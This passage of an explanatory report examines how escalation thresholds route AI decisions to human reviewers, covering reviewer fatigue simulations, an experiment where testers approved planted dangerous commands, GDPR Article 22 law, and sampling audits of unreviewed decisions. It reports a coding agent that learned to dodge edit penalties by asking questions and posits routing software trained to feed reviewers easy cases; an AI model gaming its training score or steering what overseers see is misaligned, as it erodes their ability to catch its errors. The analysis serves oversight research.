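The gap between the two systems almost disappears if reviewers are always right, but GPT-5.4 has to send them more than two thirds of its cases if they are right only 80% of the time. The comparison therefore depends partly on how accurate the reviewers are, which nobody tested.

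Chatrath and colleagues warned that routing can send reviewers harder cases, and these results show why that matters. Sonnet 5 was right on 83.7% of the answers the system accepted, but on only about 55% of those it sent for review. GPT-5.4 was right on about 56% of the answers sent for review. Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for clinicians, and if so, a success rate measured on ordinary audits would be too optimistic. The Sonnet 5 arrangement would still pass if reviewers were right 67.7% of the time, but the GPT-5.4 arrangement needs at least 80.5%.

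The same figures give a minimum for the override rates. To raise accuracy in the queue from about 55% to 90%, reviewers would have to override at least 35% of the Sonnet 5 answers they saw and 34% of the GPT-5.4 answers. As a share of all decisions, the rates would be about 10% and 13%. A hospital that tracked only overrides per reviewed case would see no real difference between the two systems, although GPT-5.4 would give its clinicians a third more work.

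### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

READY keeps the reviewers' success rate the same however many cases they receive. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, weighted towards difficult ones, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A set of rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions scoring at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead.

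The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%:

catch rate = the larger of 20% and 100% − 2% × (reviews so far − capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 80% at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. A threshold that sends too few actions for review lets dangerous ones go ahead unseen, while one that sends too many wears the reviewer out before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

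| Capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two thirds of the actions. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate has dropped to 80%, and ten dangerous actions will come up in the next 25 reviews. Adding one more action to the queue now lowers the chance of catching each of those ten by two points, so the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer of them on average. The extra review increases the expected number of catches only if the added action has more than a 25% chance of being dangerous. At the claims office, a wider queue also lowered the catch rate for claims already in it, but the cause there was rarer errors, whereas here it is the reviewer's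 tiredness.

Turan says that the result follows from the simulation's assumptions about the reviewer and is not a finding about people. The 64% and 72% figures also can't be applied to a real office, because two thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous, while nearly everything a working agent does is routine. The simulation does show that an organisation can make its system less safe by sending more actions for review, if catch rates fall quickly enough as workload rises.

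### What 1,053 people did

There is now some evidence from real people, and the results are worse than in the simulation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

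Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan assumed a decline too, but started the simulated reviewer at 100%. Real testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands when they had barely begun, so most of the misses had little to do with long sessions.

The decline is less certain than the overall catch rate because Anthropic doesn't say whether the experimenters chose the moment of the swap at random. If they didn't, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer working on a live system. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that did better.

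The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so asking for approval at every prompt would have added almost nothing. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still lets 11% through. The experiment tested only quick approval of single commands, and a person with time to review a finished piece of work might do much better.

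### Approvals, plans and interruptions

When auto mode launched in March 2026, Anthropic said that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%. The drop in rejections from 7% to 3% could mean that the agent had improved or that users had stopped reading the prompts.

The set of prompts had also changed. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. People presumably write such rules for commands they always approve, which should make questionable commands a larger share of the remaining prompts and raise the rejection rate. The rate fell instead, so something else must have outweighed this effect, but the published figures aren't enough to identify it.

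A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and users had no other reason to refuse, perfect reviewers would approve 99.9%. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence that people miss things, because the experimenters knew the right answer.

The type of request the agent makes affects the override rate more than either change. Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Suppose a developer sees 30 permission prompts and one plan in a session. At those rates, the developer rejects about 4% of these requests. If the company has a classifier handle the permission prompts and the developer reviews only the plan, the override rate per reviewed case rises to 39%, even though the agent and developer haven't changed.

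On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so approval rates from before and after that date measure different things.

People can also step in without being asked. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. Counting only rejected approval prompts would therefore suggest that experienced users correct the agent less, even though they interrupt it more.

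The rise in interruptions may not mean that users are supervising agents more closely. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may do more in each turn, which gives users more to interrupt. Many interruptions were also not corrections. Users interrupted to supply missing context or fix an error in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. A model classified the interruptions, and the company could not check the underlying conversations by hand for privacy reasons.

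Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it easier to believe that the fall in interventions was an improvement.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These percentages depend on what the system flags and do not measure the rate of harm across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

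### Could training on reversals change what reviewers see?

Developers can use people's responses to train an agent. If the agent also influences which cases people see, the training can change the routing.

Suppose the claims office trains its software to choose which claims to send for review. Each reviewed claim earns one point if the reviewer accepts the proposal and none if the reviewer reverses it. Unreviewed claims don't count towards the average. With a catch rate of 75%, claims from the most doubtful band average 0.7 points and claims from the most confident band average 0.9925. Training that raises the average score will therefore favour the confident band, producing the queue of easy claims that left more than twice as many final errors.

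Training strengthens whatever choices came before higher scores, so this can happen even if the software doesn't want approval or understand what a reviewer is. The scores here leave out the errors nobody saw. A score based on errors removed would favour the opposite choice, since reviewing a claim from the doubtful band removes an average of 0.3 errors, compared with 0.0075 for a claim from the confident band. To calculate that score, the office would also need people to find the right answers for a sample of unreviewed claims.

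The closest documented case from a deployed product concerns how often an agent asks the user a question, rather than which cases it sends to a person. The company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on real users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that bad edits lowered part of the training score, and that Composer could avoid this penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. It learned to put off risky edits this way, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the scoring.

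Jackson and colleagues describe Composer as "recognizing" that it would not be punished for code it didn't write, but the scoring rule explains the behaviour without assuming any such recognition. Some of its questions were probably useful, since the company wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. The fault was that the score never penalized excessive questions more than edits.

If Cursor had tracked only the share of edits that users rejected, the change could have looked like progress, because Composer had stopped making the edits users were most likely to reject. The drop in the number of edits revealed the problem. There appears to be no documented case of a deployed system that learned from reviewers' reversals to send them the cases they would accept.

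## Data protection law when only some people get a human decision

Under an escalation threshold, a human decides some people's cases and software decides the rest. European data protection law restricts important decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but it is hard to apply to a process that is automated for only some people.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A refused insurance claim probably counts too, because guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities treat a decision that affects someone's contractual rights as having a legal effect (Palmiotto,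 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*).

Solely automated decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A decision can be "solely" automated even if an employee handled the file. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, which describes a 2017 draft of the guidelines, reports that rubber-stamping does not avoid Article 22. The reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision". Palmiotto notes that national courts and regulators also look at reviewers' training, the chain of approval and whether reviewers considered anything besides the software's output.

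The luggage insurer's refusals are solely automated when they go out within the minute, but not when a trained employee has properly examined them. Moving the escalation threshold therefore changes which customers Article 22 covers. The insurer might argue that automation is necessary for its contracts, but this argument is harder to defend when its own staff already decide similar claims.

### Decisions made in stages

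Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified five complications that arise when a decision passes through several stages, some automated and some human. All the examples in the table are invented except the last, which adapts one from Hildebrandt's 2022 review in Jotwell.

| Complication | Example |
|---|---|
| Software alone decides for some people, although human input is adequate in general | Staff read most job applications, but software rejects everyone without a degree |
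| It is unclear which step is the decision | An agency scores a borrower, a bank applies a cut-off and an employee signs the letter |
| It is unclear whether a possible serious effect is enough or whether the effect must occur | A fraud check clears nearly everyone but freezes a few accounts |
| Early automation can rule out results before a person gets involved | Recruiters choose freely from 20 candidates whom software picked out of 2,000 |
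| Attention to the final step can hide the importance of earlier ones | An employee sets a premium after software estimates what the customer would be willing to pay |

Binns and Veale also argue that Article 22 covers favourable decisions. The GDPR refers to legal effects of any kind, whereas the EU's parallel rule for law enforcement refers to "adverse" ones. If they are right, software that only approves applications still makes automated decisions. One example is the EU's planned travel authorisation system, ETIAS, whose rules let software approve travellers who trigger no match in its checks and send the rest to an official. Some American state laws, by contrast, require a clinician only for denials.

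### How an average can hide a group

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications and its staff carefully review 3,000 of them. Some 2,000 of the applicants have defaulted on a loan before. The software refuses them with such high confidence that none of their applications reaches the escalation threshold.

| Applicants | Number | Reviewed by a person | Review share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier default | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
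| No earlier default | 8,000 | 3,000 | 37.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |

The overall review share is an average weighted by the size of each group:

0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 37.5% = 30%

The bank would report the same 30% if it reviewed 600 applications from the first group and 2,400 from the second. With an overall share of 30%, a group could make up as much as 70% of all applicants and still have no applications reviewed by a person. Reviewing more applications might not help either. If the next 1,000 reviewed also came from people with no earlier default, the overall share would rise to 40% and the other group's would stay at zero.

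The lack of review does little damage if the software's confidence is justified. But suppose it estimates a 2% chance of error for these refusals when 10% are actually wrong. The bank then wrongly refuses 200 people, and its reviewers override none of the refusals because they never see them. Both override rates would be the same if the bank had wrongly refused 20 people or 800. Checking the scores against the overall error rate might not expose the problem, because the software could overestimate the chance of error by an average of two percentage points for the other 8,000 applicants, which would cancel out the underestimate.

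Article 22 gives the right to each individual, so the bank could not defend those 2,000 refusals by saying that it carefully reviewed other people's applications. Each refusal would need to fit one of the exceptions. But a regulator who inspected only a sample of reviewed files would find competent work and might never learn about the applications that staff never see.

Routing can also send a disadvantaged group to human reviewers more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses systems that withhold the software's prediction when it is too uncertain and leave the decision to a person. Uncertain predictions tend to be more common for groups about which there is little data. In lending, applicants sent to a person wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get, even if their finances resemble those of applicants with more certain predictions.

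Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a threshold could be indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act, even though it applies the same number to everyone. The lender would have to show that the threshold was a proportionate way to reduce errors, and that alternatives such as recalibrating the scores or showing staff the prediction with a warning would not be enough. In the cases they discuss, no court has endorsed this argument about uncertainty thresholds. But they cite a 2020 judgment in which the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty by failing to investigate whether their facial recognition software was biased, and the claimant did not have to prove that it was. A public body that has never compared how often different groups get human review could be open to a similar challenge.

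### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on which step counts as the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

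In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. The referring German court had found that banks refused a consumer loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such "a determining role".

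The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it. The judgment also settled an old dispute over Article 22 by treating it as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects.

The ruling depends heavily on the German court's account of how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Palmiotto expects the idea of a determining role to be harder to apply where the facts are less clear.

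### A score that only assigns a reviewer

A triage score can determine who reads a file without recommending an outcome. Whether the score counts as a decision hardly matters when a case is refused without review, because the refusal is already a decision. It matters more for people whose cases reach a reviewer, because it could determine whether they have a right to learn how the software routed their cases.

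From 2015 to 2020, Britain's Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials examined the applications it rated riskier more closely. When two organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Before a court could hear the case, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool.

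The Home Office's argument had some merit on a narrow reading of SCHUFA, because a bank that received a low credit score almost always refused the loan, whereas an official with a high-risk visa file could still approve it. Davis and Schwemer (2023), writing before the judgment in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, favour a broad definition of "decision" but acknowledge the main objection, which is that the word "solely" would barely limit Article 22 if every automated step on the way to a human decision counted.

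The broad reading starts from the CJEU's refusal to treat SCHUFA's score as a "preparatory act". Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues that intermediate outputs can count as automated decisions if they materially affect what happens later, for example when a flag lowers someone's standing in a system and limits their future opportunities. On this view, a high-risk label that led officials to refuse nearly every application would be a decision, even if the Home Office called it something else.

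The narrow reading is more convincing where reviewers have real discretion and the outcome is open, while the broad one fits the judgment better where the route nearly settles the outcome. The rate at which reviewers agree with the software doesn't reliably distinguish these situations, because it also depends on which cases reach them. In the claims office, equally careful reviewers accepted 70% of the software's proposals in the most doubtful band and more than 99% in the most confident one. A court looking for agreement in "almost all cases" could conclude that the software was decisive in the most confident band but not in the most doubtful one.

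### The law in December 2026

Article 22 has not changed since the SCHUFA ruling. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it to list when solely automated decisions are allowed, including when they are necessary for a contract, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision. That would help the luggage insurer justify automating some claims while its staff handle others.

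On 21 October 2026, member states agreed only on their negotiating position for the GDPR changes (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

The UK, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has loosened its rule on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone unless they use sensitive data such as health records, which remain under tighter restrictions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, but the right to challenge a decision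 helps only people who use it. The ICO calls this a change to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

The British rules define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify what that means. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance published for consultation in March, will inform a statutory code of practice. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* reports that the draft interprets "decision" broadly. This may favour the broad reading of triage scores. For recruitment, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. A human appeal afterwards would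 not make the original decision a human one. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations using them to assign that job to competent people. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the duty has a similar aim to Article 22 of the GDPR. But oversight does not generally require a person to review each case, so a bank could probably comply even if its software refused many applicants without human review.

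The oversight duty does not yet apply to credit scoring. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a deal in May set a fixed timetable for the high-risk rules and postponed those for areas such as employment and credit to December 2027. The Council adopted the change in June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

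### Whether organisations must disclose the threshold

None of these laws expressly requires an organisation to publish its escalation threshold or announce changes to it. The GDPR comes closest, because people subject to an Article 22 decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In March 2022, Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna Bank over its explanation of automated credit decisions. According to Mike, Klarna had listed the types of data it used but not the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. By that standard, the luggage insurer should arguably explain that it refuses a claim without human review whenever the software recommends refusal and estimates that the chance of error is low enough. It might not have to disclose the 5% or 20% figure.

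The CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A company must explain intelligibly how it used someone's data, and cannot refuse outright by claiming a trade secret. If it wants to withhold details, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. An applicant could use this ruling to argue for disclosure of the threshold, since applicants who don't know the threshold cannot tell how close they came to getting a human reviewer.

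People whose cases reached a reviewer have a weaker claim to information about the logic involved. Mike reports that national courts in the EU disagree on whether the right to this information extends beyond Article 22 decisions. In the UK, according to Sargeant and colleagues, it now covers only decisions subject to the new safeguards. A British insurer that sent more cases to human review would therefore owe this information to fewer customers.

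The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them. That notice need not include the score at which a case goes to a human reviewer. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the software's uncertainty, whether it triggered an intervention, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. Even if the log also recorded the threshold, the people affected would not know it had changed unless the organisation chose to tell them.

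## Auditing the decisions no person reviewed

The people affected by an escalation threshold may never learn that it changed, but the organisation that changed it can measure the effect. It can use its review log alone to compare override rates at a fixed case mix, which separates the effect of routing from changes in the software or the reviewers. To find errors among unreviewed decisions, it must have people check a random sample of them. The claims office example can illustrate both methods because its true error rates are fixed in advance.

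### Override rates at a fixed case mix

In the earlier case, the office adds band B to its queue of bands C to E, and the catch rate falls from 75% to 60%. The override rate per reviewed case drops from 14.25% to 6.9%. The manager can see this drop but not the fall in the catch rate, because the log contains only the errors that reviewers noticed.

Splitting the log by band gives a clearer picture.

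| Band | Share of the old queue | Override rate before | Override rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0% | not reviewed | 2.4% |
| C | 50% | 7.5% | 6% |
| D | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| E | 20% | 30% | 24% |

The office can now calculate what the new rates would have produced in the old queue:

0.5 × 6% + 0.3 × 12% + 0.2 × 24% = 11.4%

If only the routing had changed, this calculation would have given 14.25% again. Weaker scrutiny therefore accounts for 2.85 points of the 7.35-point fall, and the easier claims in band B account for the other 4.5. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations.

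The split between scrutiny and routing depends on which queue is the standard. With the new queue as the standard instead, scrutiny would account for about 1.7 points and routing for 5.6. The office couldn't do that calculation from its log because nobody reviewed band B before the change. The override rate fell by a fifth in every band that people reviewed both before and after the change, which routing alone would not explain.

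A more accurate AI could explain it, though. In band C, an AI error rate of 10% with a catch rate of 60% gives an override rate of 6%, and so does an error rate of 8% with a catch rate of 75%. If the AI's error rate had fallen by a fifth in every band and reviewers had stayed as careful as before, the log would contain the same 2,760 overrides, but customers would have received 1,400 wrong decisions instead of 2,440.

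To find out which happened, the office can re-examine a random sample of the proposals that reviewers accepted. About 4.9% of accepted proposals are wrong if scrutiny weakened, and about 2.5% if the AI improved. The office could also add claims with known errors to the queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and count how many the reviewers catch.

The comparison fails if someone recalibrates the score. Suppose a recalibration moves 5,000 claims with a 4% error rate from band B to band C. The error rate in the larger band C is then 8%, and reviewers who catch 75% of errors override 6% of its claims. The band's override rate has again dropped from 7.5%, although the AI makes the same proposals and the reviewers are just as careful.

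Replacing the model can also change which cases go to people. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) studies ways to replace a model while still sending the same cases to a human expert. A simpler precaution is to run the old scoring alongside the new for a while and sort claims by their old bands. The office could also group claims by type and amount, which don't depend on the score.

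### A random sample of unreviewed decisions

Now suppose the office reviews only band E. Of the other 96,000 decisions, 3,600 (3.75%) are wrong, and none of them can appear in the override log. If the office draws 1,000 of the 96,000 at random and checks each one thoroughly, it should find 37 or 38 errors. The usual formula for the uncertainty is

95% interval ≈ p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ m)

where p is the share of sampled decisions that are wrong and m is the size of the sample. If the sample matches the true rate, the interval is roughly 2.6% to 4.9%, or between 2,500 and 4,700 wrong decisions. When the office reviews bands C to E, 1.75% of the 80,000 unreviewed decisions are wrong, and a sample of 1,000 gives an interval of roughly 0.9% to 2.6%.

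The error rate among unreviewed claims rose from 1.75% to 3.75% because narrowing review moved 16,000 harder claims into that group, so the rise doesn't mean the software got worse. To judge the software, the office has to add the AI's errors on claims in the review queue, which brings the total to 5,200 under both policies.

A real office would also have to estimate the errors in the queue, because reviewers miss some. It can do this with a second sample, drawn from the proposals that reviewers accepted. Each sampled claim then represents a number of claims equal to the size of its group divided by the size of the sample. The table shows a plausible result when the office reviews bands C to E.

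| Group | Claims | Sampled | Found wrong | Each stands for | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | 80,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 80 | 1,440 |
| Reviewed, proposal accepted | 17,150 | 500 | 28 | 34.3 | 960 |

The estimate is 2,400 wrong decisions, close to the true figure of 2,350. Adding the 2,850 errors that reviewers corrected gives an estimated 5,250 AI errors, compared with the true 5,200. Simply pooling the two samples would put the error rate too high, at 3.1% (46 out of 1,500) instead of about 2.4%, because accepted proposals make up a third of the sample but less than a fifth of the claims. If reviewers sometimes reverse correct decisions, the office also needs a sample of the overrides.

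A sample from just below the threshold measures the error rate among the claims that would be reviewed next. When the office reviews only band E, those claims are in band D, where 20% of decisions are wrong. Applying that rate to all 96,000 unreviewed claims would give 19,200 errors, more than five times the true number. But 20% is the right figure for deciding whether to widen review slightly, which was the purpose of the tests that U.S. Bank abandoned. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 60 claims from band D, too few to make that decision.

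### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long had to correct for the same gap in their data. Patients with an abnormal test result usually have a further examination that settles the diagnosis, while most patients with a normal result don't. Verification bias is the error from judging the test only on patients who had the further examination. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980.

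Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan. The scan is abnormal for 100 people. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have the disease. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have the disease. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

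The correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 extends each group's biopsy results to the whole group:

- abnormal scans: 100 × 50/75 = 67 cases
- normal scans: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cases

The scan therefore detected only 67 of 117 cases, or 57%. Similarly, an insurer that looked only at its review queue would conclude that people catch 75% of the AI's errors. But when the office reviews bands C to E, people catch 2,850 of the 5,200 errors, or 55%.

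The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, the chance of a biopsy does not depend on whether they have the disease. If doctors chose those 40 patients because they looked ill, the correction would overestimate how often a normal scan misses disease. Random selection removes this problem. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, therefore recommend checking every patient the software flags and a random sample of the rest. They applied this method to software that searches medical records for signs that breast cancer has returned. In a cohort of 3,336 patients, they budgeted for reading the charts of 125 to 175 patients the software had not flagged.

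### Selective labels

Sometimes the right answer for an unchecked case doesn't exist. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge grants bail. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method, contraction, relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. It starts with the defendants the most lenient judges released, has the software choose which of them to detain, and compares the results with those of stricter judges.

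Lenders face the same problem with applicants they refuse. Suppose software would approve 1,000 loans. Loan officers approved 800 of those applicants, and 40 defaulted. The officers refused the other 200, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The software's default rate could be from 4%, if all 200 would have repaid, to 24%, if none would have. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes newer work that narrows such ranges by combining results from two groups of human decision-makers in a randomised trial. These methods still can't reduce the range to a single number without further assumptions. A judge may have relied on information that isn't in the records, which is one difficulty that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also addresses.

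An insurer is usually in a better position than a lender or a court to audit decisions that no person reviewed, because an auditor can still work out the right decision on a claim from its file.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers use search terms or software to find them among hundreds of thousands of emails. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the documents the search didn't select. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that is relevant.

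A 2023 order in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* reports that Deal Genius had left 590,706 documents unreviewed. It read a sample of 2,397 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Because the sample contained only two, the true number of relevant documents left unreviewed could plausibly have been anywhere from about 60 to 1,800. Philip Favro, the court-appointed special master, estimated about 530.

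An extra search term then turned up 28 more relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. The sample covered only 0.4% of the documents, so even a random one had roughly an 89% chance of missing all 28. That makes the misses a weak reason to doubt the test, though Favro treated them as one. His decision to make the company review another 50 documents was still sensible. A targeted search finds particular errors with much less work, while a random sample is better for estimating how many there are.

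Favro also warned that a low elusion rate can mislead, because it doesn't show how many relevant documents the search found. Similarly, only 1.75% of the claims office's unreviewed decisions are wrong, but those 1,400 errors are 27% of all the errors the AI makes.

Checking only the documents that were set aside can also miss reviewers' mistakes. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron describes a study by the law firm Redgrave in which 24 reviewers and a machine-learning tool searched 45,004 documents. The standard check of the documents they set aside indicated that they had found 100% of the relevant ones, but a random sample of the whole collection indicated 64%. Cameron explains that documents reviewers wrongly marked as irrelevant went back into the software as training examples, and the standard check could not detect these mistakes.

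The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 53% to 75%. That figure may not be typical, because the researchers deliberately chose a difficult collection, according to eDiscovery Today's *5 Lessons from an Independent Study* (2026). *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant.

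### Who checks the sample

An audit's accuracy depends on the people who label the sample. In the Redgrave study, the AI was judged against the labels of a single expert, who marked 73 of 1,000 documents as relevant. After reading the AI's reasons for disagreeing, he changed ten other documents from irrelevant to relevant. If the changes were correct, he had originally missed 12% of the relevant documents. But Cameron points out that nobody tested whether they were correct or the AI had merely persuaded him. An auditor should therefore decide each case before seeing the software's answer.

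*One note in three* (2026), which examines AI-written medical notes, cites a larger disagreement, in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of a set of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The company that sells the automated reviewer produced that comparison, and some of the extra errors may be false alarms. Using AI to label the sample also has the same problem as Meta's prevalence figures, because a model related to the one that made the original decisions may repeat its mistakes.

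Labelling mistakes matter more when errors are rare. If s is the share of wrong decisions that auditors recognise and f is the share of correct decisions they mistakenly call wrong, then

measured error rate = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × f

If 1.75% of decisions are wrong, and the audit catches 80% of those errors (s) but also flags 1% of correct decisions (f), it will report an error rate of 2.4%. With no false alarms, it would report 1.4%. The office can estimate s and f by adding claims with known answers to the sample, then use them to calculate the true rate from the reported one.

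The planted claims also make errors more common, which may keep auditors alert. Epping and colleagues tested this kind of change in a real labelling operation by varying how common positive cases were among the cases with known answers. They found that when positive cases were rare, combining several people's judgements worked better if each person gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The office has to leave the planted claims out when it calculates the error rate.

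### When errors are rare

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the unreviewed decisions contain none. Tang and colleagues give an exact upper limit, the largest number of errors that would still leave at least a 2.5% chance of drawing an error-free sample. If the office checked 1,000 of 80,000 unreviewed claims and found no errors, the limit would be about 290 wrong decisions among the 80,000.

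A single case can also change the result. In Cronin and Vickers' example, 40 people with normal scans had a biopsy. The corrected detection rate is 77% if two of them have the disease, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. An office with few errors should therefore report the whole interval instead of a single figure. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* reports a range of 0.06% to 0.81% for a sample of 1,078 documents with three relevant ones.

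Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random checks to set the threshold itself. A person reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-checks a small random share of those above it. Each error found in the queue lowers the threshold slightly. An error found by a spot check raises it much more, because it stands for many others that nobody saw. The share of AI errors that escape review then settles near a target that the organisation has chosen. The gap between the two is at most

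(1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ spot-check share) ÷ number of AI errors

The step size controls how far each error moves the threshold. With a step size of 0.01, spot checks on 1% of decisions and the claims office's 5,200 errors, the gap is at most 3.8 percentage points. With only 50 errors, the limit would be 400 points, which guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors, which limits the share of all decisions that are both wrong and unreviewed. Both versions assume that the human auditor is always right.

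### What an audit costs

If a thorough check takes an hour and an ordinary review takes ten minutes, auditing 1,000 claims takes as long as 6,000 ordinary reviews. An office that reviews only the 4,000 claims in band E would spend more time on the audit than on its queue. Checking 250 claims instead would take a quarter of the time but double the width of the interval, which would then run from 1.4% to 6.1%.

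The office can get more from the same number of checks by sampling doubtful claims more heavily. Tang and colleagues describe a standard method that sets each band's share of the sample in proportion to

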